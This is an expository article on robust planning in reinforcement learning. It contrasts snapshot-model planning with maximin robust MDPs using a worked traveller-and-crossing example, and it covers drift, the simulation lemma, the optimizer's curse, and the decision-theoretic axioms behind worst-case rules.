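# Robust planning under model uncertainty: maximin policies and snapshot-model planning in reinforcement learning

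## Planning with a model that may be wrong

Robust planning is the area of artificial intelligence and operations research concerned with choosing actions using a model that may be wrong. A planner for a delivery robot or a glider, for example, uses a model of how the world responds to each action to compute what to do. Planners usually treat the best available model as true and choose the plan that does best under it. A robust planner instead considers a set of plausible models and chooses the plan whose worst result across the set is highest. The two approaches can lead to opposite actions from the same data, and neither is always better.

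Maximin policies and snapshot-model planning both use the Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical framework for making decisions in sequence. Operations researchers developed it in the late 1940s and 1950s, often for inventory management. According to Grand-Clément's lecture notes, *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), the robust version became an active research area in the mid-2000s.

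### States, actions, rewards and value

A state describes the situation at one moment, such as a position on a map. In each state the agent picks an action. The transition model P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. The agent also receives a reward r(s, a, s′) for each step, which is negative if the step is undesirable. The Markov assumption is that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The state description can include anything from the past that matters, so this assumption is less restrictive than it sounds.

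A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It may consult the entire history and it may roll dice, but in an ordinary MDP with finitely many states and actions it needs to do neither. As Grand-Clément proves, some policy that looks only at the current state, and always picks the same action there, does at least as well as any other from every starting point. (Robust problems can lose this convenience.)

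The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of rewards over time with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + γ³ r₃ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 received three steps from now counts as 7.29. One interpretation, used in the first models of the 1950s, is that at every step the process has a probability of 1 − γ of ending and gives no further reward if it does. Because transitions are random, the return is too, and the value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onward.

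Finding the best policy would be easy if the agent could simply grab the largest reward on offer. It can't, because a lucrative step may lead somewhere bad. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, deals with this by tying the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it. In words: the value of a state, for an agent that acts as well as possible, is the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads, averaged over the places it might lead. In symbols:

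V(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · ( r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) )

The maximum runs over actions and the sum over next states. There is one such equation per state, and V appears on both sides, so the equations must be solved together. Value iteration starts with any numbers for V, computes the right-hand side for every state, uses the results as the new V, and repeats. For γ below 1, each of these sweeps multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ, so at γ = 0.9, 22 sweeps are enough to cut the error at least tenfold. The equations have exactly one solution, and choosing an action that attains the maximum in each state gives an optimal policy. The work per sweep grows with the number of actions times the square of the number of states, which is negligible for a small table but impractical if the states are camera images.

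All of this takes P as given. If P is wrong, the same calculation still produces a policy, but one that is optimal for the wrong model. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) write in their tutorial survey, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, that exact knowledge of the transition probabilities is a core requirement of the MDP framework that often cannot be met in practice.

### Two roads

Consider a traveller at a fork. The short road leads to a crossing. If the crossing holds, the traveller earns 10; if it fails, which happens with probability q, the traveller loses 50. The short road is therefore worth

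10 (1 − q) − 50 q = 10 − 60q

on average. The long road pays a sure 7. The traveller has to choose now, reaches the crossing three steps later, and cannot turn back in between. Both roads pay out at the same step, so discounting would shrink the two amounts equally and the example can do without it (γ = 1).

Today q = 0.02. We solve the Bellman equation backward, starting from the far end. At the crossing, the short road is worth 10 − 60 × 0.02 = 8.8. The states leading to the crossing offer no choice or reward, so each is also worth 8.8. At the fork, the traveller compares 8.8 with 7 and takes the short road, for an expected advantage of 1.8.

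This is the answer of a snapshot planner, which plans as if the current model will never change. *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes, a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lecarpentier and Rachelson, 2019) compares such a model to a photograph and tests planners on a similar grid world, with a near goal, a far goal, and bridges that may become slippery after the agent sets out.

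The snapshot answer is correct if its premise holds. But the two roads tie at q = 0.05, only three percentage points from today's figure, and the possible loss from taking the short road is much larger than the possible gain. If the crossing were perfectly safe, the short road would be worth only 3 more than the long one. At q = 0.5, the short road is worth −20, which is 27 less than the long road.

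### Planning and learning by trial

"Planning" has several meanings in neighbouring fields. *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, uses it for any computation that takes a model as input and produces or improves a policy. Some planners work out a full policy in advance. Others, including those of Lecarpentier and Rachelson, search ahead from the current state, choose one action, take it, and search again from the next state.

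In model-free reinforcement learning, the agent has no model and learns by acting, observing the reward, and adjusting. Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish planning from this kind of learning by what they call reversible access. A planner can return to the same state in its model any number of times and try different actions, while an agent that learns by trial must continue from the state it has reached. On the short road, such an agent would have to fall through the crossing to learn that it can fail, with a penalty of 50 each time. Learning would also be slow, because with q = 0.02 the crossing fails on average only once in fifty attempts.

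A maze experiment in the same chapter illustrates how a model can reduce the amount of real experience an agent needs. In a maze with 47 states, an agent that learned only from real steps took about 25 rounds to reach near-optimal performance. With five simulated steps for every real one, it took about five rounds, and with fifty, about three. The conditions favored planning, though, because everything in the agent's model of the maze was correct.

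Many systems both plan and learn. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, searches ahead with a model and learns a policy from the results. Its model is the rules of the game, which are known exactly and do not change. Moerland and colleagues note that methods with a known model can ignore model uncertainty, whereas methods that learn their model typically have to account for it. The traveller's model is learned, because someone had to find out the value of q.

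### Chance, estimation error and drift

Suppose first that q is exactly 0.02 and will stay there, so one crossing in fifty fails on average. This is chance within a known model, which the literature calls aleatoric uncertainty, and further study cannot remove it. Ordinary MDPs handle it well because the Bellman equation averages over next states. Badings and colleagues (2023) write in *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* that MDPs capture this kind of uncertainty sufficiently but do not account robustly for ignorance of the model itself.

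That ignorance, epistemic uncertainty, is what a finite set of data leaves behind. The simplest way to estimate a transition model is to count:

P̂(s′ | s, a) = (times s′ followed a in s) / (times the agent took a in s)

If two of the last hundred crossings failed, the estimated failure rate is q = 0.02. But if the true rate were 0.05, at which the roads have equal value, there would still be about a 12% chance of two or fewer failures in a hundred crossings. Twenty failures in a thousand crossings would give the same estimate, but the chance of twenty or fewer at a true rate of 0.05 is below one in a hundred thousand. The snapshot planner treats both cases the same, since only the ratio enters the Bellman equation. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023), a thesis that covers both kinds of uncertainty, distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, which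 more data reduces, from aleatoric uncertainty, which more data does not change.

*Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) describes optimal policies as usually highly sensitive to small changes in the transition probabilities, which leads to worse performance. The road example suggests this claim needs some qualification. A shift from 0.04 to 0.06 changes the best choice, but a traveller who doesn't switch roads loses only 0.6, because the two roads are almost equally good near a tie. A shift from 0.02 to 0.03 doesn't change the best choice. Serious losses require either a large error or a steep penalty like the one on the short road.

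A model can also be wrong because of drift, a change in the true probabilities or rewards after the data was collected. For example, rain may weaken the crossing while the traveller is still walking towards it. Drift doesn't fit neatly into the usual two-way division. It is a kind of ignorance, but more of the old data doesn't reduce it, since a thousand crossings from last summer only help estimate last summer's q. Old data can even make it harder to adapt to the change. Moerland and colleagues fitted a small neural network to 150 observations from the original dynamics and 50 from the changed dynamics, without marking the change, and the network had trouble adapting because it was still fitting the outdated points.

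Drift may do only temporary harm when an agent can try again. Sutton and Barto ran their planning agents in a maze whose short path closed after 1,000 steps while a longer one opened on the other side. The agents wandered behind the barrier for a while without earning anything, then found the new route and did well from there. The traveller cannot turn back, so learning at the second step that the crossing has deteriorated doesn't help, and any protection has to come from the choice at the fork.

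A learned model can also be wrong because it generalises badly to situations outside its data. This is a serious problem with neural networks but hardly arises with a table of counts.

### Two decision rules

Write R(π, P) for the expected return of policy π when P is the true transition model. The first decision rule plugs in the single best estimate P̂:

choose π to maximise R(π, P̂)

The second keeps a set 𝒫 of models that the planner treats as possible, the uncertainty set, and scores every policy by its lowest expected return over that set:

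choose π to maximise min R(π, P) over all P in 𝒫

A policy that solves the second problem is a maximin policy. Writers often describe it as a game in which the agent picks a policy and an adversary, usually called nature, then picks the worst model in the set for that policy. The adversary is a device for computing guarantees, and using it does not assume that the world is hostile.

The maximin rule averages over chance within each model and takes the worst case only across models. A planner who looked only at worst outcomes would never take the short road, because its worst outcome is −50 for any q above zero. The maximin traveller does take it, as the snapshot traveller does, if every q in the set is below 0.05.

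So the second rule, unlike the first, requires deciding which values of q to count as possible. Today's figure of 0.02 is not enough to decide this, because the decision depends on how good the data were and how fast crossings decay.

Grand-Clément motivates the second rule by noting that values depend on the transition probabilities in a complicated way, so it is unclear whether a policy that performs well for P̂ would also perform well for other models, even close ones. That is a good reason to check models close to P̂, but it doesn't show that guarding against the worst of them is worth the possible loss in expected value. If q is still 0.02 when the travellers arrive, the one who took the long road out of caution has given up 1.8 in expectation.

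## How drift and estimation error expose a snapshot planner

At the fork, the traveller's model assigns a fixed failure rate of 0.02 to a crossing three steps away. That rate can change before the traveller arrives, so the environment needs a model that depends on time. Lecarpentier and Rachelson define a non-stationary MDP as an MDP whose transition probabilities pₜ(s′ | s, a) and rewards rₜ(s, a, s′) depend on the time step t. The snapshot at time t₀ is the ordinary MDP obtained by freezing both functions at t₀. It is guaranteed to match the environment only at t₀. If the failure rate q rises by 0.16 per step, it is 0.02, 0.18, 0.34 and 0.50 in the successive snapshots, but the plan made at the fork uses 0.02 throughout.

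Formally, adding time to the state turns a non-stationary MDP into a stationary one. This helps a robot that meets the same rush hour every day and can learn what to expect at five o'clock. But an agent that goes through the sequence only once can't learn this way, because it can't collect data about step 3 before reaching it.

Lecarpentier and Rachelson also limit drift to at most Lᵣ per step for rewards and Lₚ per step for transition probabilities. They measure the change in transition probabilities by Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it travels. If all states are one unit apart, this equals the amount of probability moved, so the crossing above drifts at Lₚ = 0.16. The agent receives a correct snapshot at every step but no forecast.

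### What replanning can fix

There is still a good case for planning with the snapshot, which requires only one model, one run of an ordinary algorithm, and no forecast of how the world will change. An agent that replans at every step also never acts on a model more than one step old. If drift is slow and mistakes are easy to reverse, a more elaborate method may gain little.

Planning competitions provide some evidence for this, although they test a different kind of model error. The original version of the planner in *FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) keeps only the most likely outcome of each action, plans as if that outcome were certain, and replans whenever something unexpected happens. It won the first international probabilistic planning competition in 2004, against entrants that mostly solved MDPs. A later version is even more optimistic, planning as if it could choose which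 of an action's possible outcomes occurs. Though not an official entry in the 2006 competition, it came first in five of the nine problem domains and never worse than second.

Both versions did well at stacking blocks, where a failed action drops a block on the table and the agent can pick it up again. They failed most trials on several 2004 problems with dead ends, including one where blocks can explode. The planners that reasoned explicitly about probabilities did no better on the exploding blocks, so the right kind of model was not enough there. In *JaxPlan and GurobiPlan* (2024), Gimelfarb, Taitler and Sanner still treat replanning as a strong baseline and note that most winners of later competitions replan after each action.

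These planners modelled chance incorrectly, but their environments did not change. Practice is similar when the environment drifts, though there is less evidence. *Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates* (2026) describes the handling of drift in tree search as often heuristic.

### Actions that cannot be undone

Replanning fails when the agent commits to a course of action before it receives the snapshot that would have changed its plan. The traveller can compute a new plan at every step of the short road but has no choice of action there, so the expected loss at q = 0.5 is still 27.

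Now suppose the traveller can turn back at the crossing and still reach the long road's destination late, for a payoff of 5. The traveller makes the same plan at the fork as before, but at the crossing compares 10 − 60q with 5 and turns back if q is above about 0.083. With q = 0.5, choosing the short road now reduces the payoff by 2 instead of 27.

Let p be the probability that the crossing deteriorates to q = 0.5 on the way, and suppose q otherwise stays at 0.02. The short road is the better choice only for p below 6.25% if turning back is impossible, but for p up to about 47% if it is possible. A snapshot planner that doesn't model drift does fine in most versions of the problem that allow turning back.

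Replanning can use an escape route if one exists, but snapshot planning gives the agent no reason to spend extra effort keeping one available. Suppose a slide and a footpath lead to the same crossing. The slide allows no return, while the footpath does but takes 0.1 more effort. The snapshot values are 8.8 for the slide and 8.7 for the footpath, so the planner takes the slide. Under a frozen model the traveller will never want to turn back, so the planner places no value on being able to. But the footpath is actually better whenever p exceeds 0.004.

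In 2007, Iain Little and Sylvie Thiébaux identified the conditions under which a planner does worse by ignoring chance. According to the summary in *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018), the problem must have more than one route to the goal, a real choice between them, and a dead end that the agent can make less likely without giving up on the goal. In their example, a person stuck on a roof can call for help or climb down, and climbing down carries a 40% chance of a fatal fall. A planner that keeps only the most likely outcome treats the climb as safe and would replan only after the fall, which is too late. Drift can create the same situation in a model that had no dead end when the agent made its plan.

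Theoretical guarantees for replanning under drift tend to rule this situation out. In *Dynamic Regret in Time-varying MDPs with Intermittent Information*, Musavi and Ornik (2026) study an agent that updates its model only occasionally and holds it fixed in between. They bound its regret, the return it loses compared with a planner that knows the whole future sequence of models. The main contribution from the gaps between updates grows only in proportion to the length of the gap and the speed of drift, partly because of mixing, the tendency of different starting points to lead eventually to similar distributions over states. A companion paper, *When Should a Robot Replan?* (Musavi, Puthumanaillam and colleagues, 2026), states the mixing assumption explicitly. From any two starting states, the agent's policy and the best policy must lead to distributions over states that overlap by some minimum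 amount after a fixed number of steps. The agent can therefore get from any state to the best one in finite expected time. A traveller who has fallen to the bottom of a river can't get out, so the bound doesn't cover the short road.

The same paper tests a small quadrotor in simulated wind, with six updates allowed over 60 steps. Without obstacles, the timing of the updates hardly mattered, and every schedule reached the goal in 13 to 15 of 15 layouts. Among dense obstacles, a schedule that updated when a stale plan looked harmful succeeded in 11 layouts, evenly spaced updates in 8, and updates bunched at the start in 6. Fifteen layouts is a small sample, but collisions ranked the schedules in the same order, at 0.47, 0.87 and 1.27 per layout.

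### From model error to value error

The road example has one uncertain step. In longer problems, a small error in the model can affect every step, and the simulation lemma bounds the total effect. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced the lemma to study exploration. Apart from notation, the proof below is the one Lobel and Parr reproduce in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024).

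Take a fixed policy and compare its value V in the true MDP with its value V̂ in the model. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, so that every value lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). Let ε_R be the largest error in the expected reward of a step, and ε the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states. (Many papers use the sum of absolute differences instead, which is 2ε.) Subtract one Bellman equation from the other, then add and subtract the term Σ P̂ V:

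V(s) − V̂(s) = [ r(s) − r̂(s) ] + γ Σₛ′ [ P(s′ | s) − P̂(s′ | s) ] V(s′) + γ Σₛ′ P̂(s′ | s) [ V(s′) − V̂(s′) ]

The first bracket is at most ε_R. The second term moves a share ε of probability between states whose values differ by at most 1/(1 − γ), so it is at most γε/(1 − γ). The third is an average of the gaps at the next states, so it is at most γD, where D is the largest gap anywhere. Together,

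D ≤ ε_R + γε/(1 − γ) + γD

and solving for D gives the lemma:

D ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε/(1 − γ)²

One of the two factors of 1/(1 − γ) comes from the value lost through a single wrong transition, which can replace the best possible future with the worst. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) writes this factor as V_max, the highest possible value. The other factor arises because the model can get the transition wrong at every step, and a discounted problem has an effective length of 1/(1 − γ) steps. A reward error has only the second factor, because a wrong reward doesn't put the agent in the wrong state. According to *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), this kind of quadratic growth is why some methods simulate only short stretches of fewer than ten steps in a learned model.

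For long horizons, the lemma is too pessimistic. It charges for misplacing the same probability again and again, although an agent that has already gone astray can't go astray a second time from the right path. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the true and modelled distributions over states still overlap, which is at least (1 − ε)ᵗ after t steps. With correct rewards this gives

D ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

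and no better bound is possible. They show this with two states that the agent never leaves in reality, one paying 1 per step and the other 0, and a model in which the good state leaks into the bad one with probability ε. The leak acts like extra discounting. For ε = 0.01, the numbers are:

| Discount factor γ | Highest possible value | Simulation lemma | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
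| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

The error grows quadratically as long as ε is well below 1 − γ. Beyond that it levels off, because it has nearly reached its largest possible value. At γ = 0.99, a model that is 99% right about each step can still get half of a policy's value wrong. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites Lobel and Parr's result as a reason to improve how models are learned instead of looking for better bounds.

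A wrong value matters only if it leads to a wrong action. Lobel and Parr show that if the model's error in any policy's value is at most D, the policy that is best in the model falls short of the truly best policy by at most 2D. The factor of two arises because the model may undervalue the truly best policy and also overvalue the chosen one. In the road example, the model can only overvalue the short road, because the long road is worth 7 whatever happens. Drift from 0.02 to 0.5 lowers the short road's value by 28.8. The short road had an advantage of 1.8 at the fork, so a traveller who takes it ends up 27 worse off than on the long road.

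The lemma compares two models that both stay fixed. Under continuing drift, a snapshot that is exact now may be off by ε at the next step, 2ε at the one after, and so on. Applying the same recursion to these errors gives a bound of γ²ε/(1 − γ)³, with the third factor of 1/(1 − γ) coming from the growth in error. At γ = 0.9, a constant error of 0.001 can change a value by at most 0.09, whereas drift of 0.001 per step can change it by up to 0.81. This bound applies to a forecast for a policy the agent keeps following, but an agent that replans can abandon the policy if it is still able to.

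### A tighter bound that does not hold

Lecarpentier and Rachelson state a much more favourable result. For a fixed policy and two snapshots taken at times t₀ and t, their bound on the change in value is

|t − t₀| · L_R/(1 − γ), with L_R = Lₚ + Lᵣ

Transition drift gets only one factor of 1/(1 − γ) here. If this were right, a planner could look much further ahead with an old snapshot than the simulation lemma suggests. It isn't right in general, as a small example shows. (The example and its numbers are a fresh calculation, not a published correction.)

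Let γ = 0.9 and let rewards lie between −1 and 1, as in the paper. In state s₀, the agent receives no reward and moves to a good state, where it receives +1 per step forever. One time step later, the transition from s₀ has changed, and the agent now has a 0.01 probability of moving to a bad state, where it receives −1 per step forever. The good state has value 10 and the bad state −10, so the value of s₀ falls from 0.9 × 10 = 9 to 0.9 × (9.9 − 0.1) = 8.82, a change of 0.18. All states are at distance 1 from each other and the rewards don't drift, so L_R = Lₚ = 0.01, and the bound allows a change of only 0.01/0.1 = 0.1.

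The loss is larger when the drift affects a step that the agent repeats. If the good state starts to leak into the bad one with probability 0.01 per step, its value falls from 10 to about 8.35, but the bound is still 0.1. This is Lobel and Parr's worst case with the rewards rescaled to run from −1 to 1. The bound therefore needs the missing factor of 1/(1 − γ), not just a larger constant.

The error is in the step of the proof that treats the value function as 1-Lipschitz, meaning that it differs by at most 1 between states one unit apart. The Wasserstein distance limits how much a function's average can change when the distribution changes, provided that the function is 1-Lipschitz. The proof justifies this step by bounding the value function by 1/(1 − γ), a constant, and constant functions are 1-Lipschitz. But a function bounded by a constant can still change sharply between nearby states.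 In the example, the value function drops by 20 between neighbouring states. On the road, the far bank and the water may be a few metres apart, with payoffs of 10 and −50. The same error, on a smaller scale, affects the claim that expected rewards drift by at most Lₚ + Lᵣ, since states one unit apart can have rewards of +1 and −1.

Assuming that values differ by at most K per unit of distance repairs the argument. Transition drift then contributes at most γKLₚ/(1 − γ) per time step. In the example, K = 20 gives a bound of 1.8, which covers the actual change of 1.65. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) derives a similar bound for deterministic environments from limits on how sharply the rewards, the policy and the next state respond to small changes. Its second factor depends on whether nearby states have similar futures. The factor is small if the dynamics quickly pull those states together,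 but it is 1/(1 − γ) again if they stay the same distance apart. The single-factor bound may therefore be plausible for a glider in smooth air, but not for a system near a cliff.

The practical consequences for the 2019 work are limited. Its search algorithm can use the bound to make a pessimistic estimate for states at the edge of the search, and that estimate may not be pessimistic enough. The published bridge experiment is unaffected because its search ran all the way to final states and used no such estimate. In that experiment, the snapshot planner's average return ranged from 0.48 to −0.78, depending on which bridge became slippery.

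### Why planning seeks out errors

The bounds so far hold for any policy, including one picked at random. A planner picks the policy that looks best, and this makes matters worse, because an action can look best either by being good or by having a favourable error. Let Q̂(a) be the estimated value of action a. The largest estimate is at least as large as any particular one, so on average

E[ maxₐ Q̂(a) ] ≥ maxₐ E[ Q̂(a) ]

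Even if each estimate is right on average, the highest is usually too high. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and showed that decision makers should expect to be disappointed by the option they choose.

Suppose ten actions all have a true value of 0 and the planner estimates each with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. The highest estimate is then about 1.54 on average, and with a hundred actions it is about 2.5. If the noise is in the rewards and the agent faces such a choice at every step, the errors accumulate through the Bellman equation. With ten actions and γ = 0.9, the planner's estimated return is about 15.4, although every policy's true return is 0.

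In that example, the planner misjudges the value but loses nothing by its choice, because all the actions are equally good. It does lose when some estimates are noisier than others, because it tends to choose the actions with the noisier estimates. Suppose one action has a value of exactly 1, known from long experience, and the other nine have a true value of 0 and the same noise as before. There is about a 79% chance that at least one of the nine appears to be worth more than 1, in which case the planner passes over the best action.

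The same thing happens with crossings. Suppose the traveller can choose from ten crossings, each with a true failure rate of 0.05 and its own hundred observations. The chance of seeing two or fewer failures is 12% for any given crossing, but the chance that at least one of the ten has so few is about 72%. When that happens, the traveller will pick the crossing with the fewest observed failures and expect at least 8.8 from a road whose true value is 7.

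Smith and Winkler (2007) report in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart. If one road is far better than the rest, noise rarely changes which road ranks first. The effect is largest when there are many similar options and little data on each, which roughly describes most large planning problems. Learned neural models create more ways for it to arise, and Seo and Bajcsy (2026) warn in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* that safety checks run on a single learned model may overestimate safety.

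Drift can produce the same bias without any estimation error. If conditions fluctuate around a typical level, the route that looks best today is more likely than the others to be at a temporary high. A planner with a perfect snapshot will then tend to choose routes that are about to get worse.

An agent that can try again is partly protected from overestimates, because it takes the overestimated actions, collects data on them, and lowers its estimates. Underestimates can persist much longer, since the agent avoids the actions that would correct them. Replanning without new data corrects neither error.

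## The maximin criterion and the set of possible models

To guard against the errors that snapshot planning seeks out, a robust planner solves a different problem. A robust MDP has the states, actions and rewards of an ordinary MDP, but an uncertainty set 𝒫 takes the place of the single transition model. The agent looks for a policy that attains

z* = sup over policies π of [ inf over models P in 𝒫 of R(π, P) ]

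where R(π, P) is the expected return of π under P. The infimum (inf) is the highest number that π's return never falls below anywhere in the set. The supremum (sup) is the lowest number that no policy's infimum exceeds. They stand in for the minimum and maximum because an infinite set need not contain a worst model. If q could take every value below 0.08 but not 0.08 itself, no q would be the worst, yet the infimum for the short road would still be 10 − 60 × 0.08 = 5.2. Grand-Clément proves that some policy always attains the supremum, and that every policy has a worst model if 𝒫 includes its own boundary.

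The agent commits to a policy before the adversary chooses a model, but the policy can depend on the history, so the agent can still react to what it observes. Most of the theory concerns uncertain transition probabilities because uncertain rewards are somewhat easier to handle.

### From Wald's rule to robust MDPs

Abraham Wald developed the underlying rule between 1939 and 1950. He worked with losses instead of rewards, so his version is minimax, which selects the procedure whose largest expected loss is smallest. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, quote his view that minimax is generally reasonable when no prior distribution exists or the experimenter does not know it.

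Satia and Lave (1973), in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities*, applied the maximin criterion to MDPs. They considered an adversary who picks the worst transition probabilities (max-min) and a helper who picks the best (max-max). They also studied a Bayesian version, which assigns probabilities to the models, and used the max-min policy to bound its return from below and the max-max policy to bound it from above. Their set of possible models was a polytope, a region with flat faces, but they did not discuss how a planner would get one.

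In *Markov Decision Processes with Imprecise Transition Probabilities*, White and Eldeib (1994) later gave new algorithms for sets described by linear inequalities, which they thought suitable for confidence limits and verbal statements about likelihood. In *Solving Uncertain Markov Decision Problems*, Bagnell, Ng and Schneider (2001) connected the problem to robust control, the branch of engineering that designs controllers to tolerate disturbances.

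The modern form comes from two independent papers, *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002; journal version 2005) and *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005). Both build the set of possible models from data at a chosen level of confidence and show that solving the robust problem then takes little more computation than solving an ordinary MDP. This result depends on rectangularity, which lets the adversary choose separately for each state and action. Both papers address estimation error, not drift. Iyengar also drew on economics, where Gilboa and Schmeidler had already worked out which preferences lead to a worst-case rule.

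### Three premises and their critics

The argument for maximin holds only if the set of possible models contains the true one, the planner has no trustworthy probabilities over the set, and low returns matter more than high ones.

The set may not contain the true model. The planner builds it from the same data and assumptions as the snapshot, so both can be wrong for the same reason. Only the set of all transition models is certain to contain the true one, and that set is useless. At q = 1 the short road is worth −50, so a maximin traveller who considers every q possible will never take it, however many people have crossed safely.

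Statistical methods can limit the chance that the set excludes the true model, and the harm is limited if the true model is close to one in the set. Suppose rewards are known and lie between 0 and 1, and some model in the set has transition probabilities within total variation distance ε of the true ones at every state and action. By the simulation lemma, every policy's true value is then at most γε/(1 − γ)² below its worst-case value over the set, where γ is the discount factor. This bound grows with ε, so it offers little protection when the true model is far from every model in the set.

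The claim that there are no trustworthy probabilities is more controversial. Leonard Savage's axioms of rational choice, published in 1954, imply that a decision maker who follows them acts as if using a single probability distribution. In *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty*, Sims (2001) views worst-case methods in economics as appealing shortcuts, but not as improvements on decisions that follow Savage's axioms. A traveller who has good reason to think q = 0.03 is much more likely than q = 0.08 ignores that knowledge by planning only for 0.08.

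This objection is fair when the traveller has only one unknown number. But an MDP with 100 states and five actions has 500 next-state distributions with 99 free probabilities each, or 49,500 unknowns. In *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui argue that the Bayesian approach is hard to apply because it needs a complete prior distribution over all these unknowns. A maximin planner needs only an estimate and a radius for each next-state distribution. Maximin is therefore a practical shortcut, which is roughly how Sims describes it.

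Giving every possibility equal probability doesn't settle the choice either. Suppose the traveller knows only that q lies between 0.02 and 0.10. Equal weight on every q gives an average of 0.06, so the short road is worth 6.4 and the long road is better. But the traveller could just as well put equal weight on every value of the average number of crossings per failure, which lies between 10 and 50. The average q is then about 0.040, so the short road is worth about 7.6 and is the better choice. Hubin (1980) accepts that such contradictions defeat the equal-probability rule but denies that maximin must therefore be adopted, since there are other rules for choosing under ignorance, such as minimising the largest possible regret.

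The best-known objection to the third premise is Harsanyi's *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), a reply to the philosopher John Rawls. In his example, someone in New York can have a dull, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago, but has to fly to take the Chicago job. The plane might crash, so someone who considers only the worst outcome stays in New York however safe flying is, which is the kind of decision Harsanyi calls absurd.

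A robust MDP avoids the absurd conclusion of Harsanyi's example if the set of models is sensible, because it averages over chance outcomes within each model. Suppose the Chicago job is worth 100, the New York job 10 and a fatal crash −1,000,000. If the plausible crash probabilities go up to one in a million, flying is worth about 99 at worst, so the maximin choice is to fly. If they go up to one in a thousand, flying is worth about −900 at worst, and the maximin choice is again the New York job.

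Part of the objection holds even when the set is well chosen. Under maximin, a policy that returns 7 under every model ranks above one that returns 6.9 under a single model and 10 under all the others. This ranking makes sense if a return below 7 means a wrecked robot, but it is hard to defend for a delivery firm that makes the same choice every day and cares about total profit. Barlevy (2010) argues in *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy* that worst-case planning does not always make policymakers respond more aggressively to news, although critics have associated it with overreaction.

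### The axioms behind the rule

In the 1989 journal version of their paper, Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the worst-case rule from assumptions about preferences. They start from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A holds 50 black and 50 red balls, and urn B holds 100 balls in an unknown mix of the two colours. A correct bet on the colour of a drawn ball pays $100. Many people don't care which colour they bet on, but prefer betting on urn A to urn B. No single probability distribution fits these preferences, because black and red from urn B would each need a probability below one half, but the two probabilities must add up to 1.

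A set of probabilities does fit. If black from urn B has a probability somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, a bet on either colour is worth $40 at worst, against $50 for urn A. (This assumes that the person values money in proportion to its amount.)

In the formal version an act assigns a lottery to each state of nature, meaning each way the unknown facts could turn out. The axioms are:

- Weak order: the agent can rank any two acts, and the rankings are transitive.
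- Certainty independence: mixing two acts with the same constant act, in the same proportion, does not change their ranking. A constant act gives the same lottery in every state of nature.
- Continuity: if f is better than g and g is better than h, some mixture of f and h is better than g and some other mixture is worse.
- Monotonicity: an act that is at least as good in every state of nature is at least as good overall.
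- Uncertainty aversion: if the agent is indifferent between two acts, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.
- Non-degeneracy: the agent is not indifferent between all acts.

Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that preferences satisfy the first five axioms exactly when the agent ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over some closed, convex set C of probability distributions. If the preferences also satisfy the sixth axiom, they determine C uniquely.

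Uncertainty aversion is the most important assumption here. Someone who tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on in urn B wins with probability one half whatever the urn contains, so if a bet on either colour alone is worth $40 to them, the coin toss raises that to $50. Ordinary expected utility rules out this gain because its independence axiom covers mixing with any act, not just constant ones. If bets on black and red are equally good, an equal mix of the two must be equally good too. Gilboa and Schmeidler object that this ignores hedging.

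To apply the axioms to a robust MDP, let the states of nature be the models in 𝒫, so that each policy is an act. If C contains every distribution over 𝒫, the lowest average is the return under the worst model, and the rule is maximin. If C contains only one distribution, the rule is Bayesian. Both rules satisfy the axioms, as do those in between, such as the rule for a C that never gives the worst model more than half the weight. The axioms therefore support using a set of probabilities, but they don't require a planner to ignore probabilities altogether, or require C to match the facts.

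### The coverage guarantee

The statistical argument for maximin is simpler and doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. Let P⁰ be the true model, and suppose the planner's method of building 𝒫 from data captures P⁰ with probability at least 1 − δ. Let π* be the maximin policy and z* its computed worst-case value. Then

Prob( R(π*, P⁰) ≥ z* ) ≥ 1 − δ

To prove it, suppose that P⁰ is in 𝒫. The expected return of π* under P⁰ is then at least its lowest expected return over 𝒫, which is z*. Since P⁰ is in 𝒫 with probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds with at least that probability. Grand-Clément leaves the proof as an exercise, and *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem, 2010) states the result for confidence regions built from an observation history.

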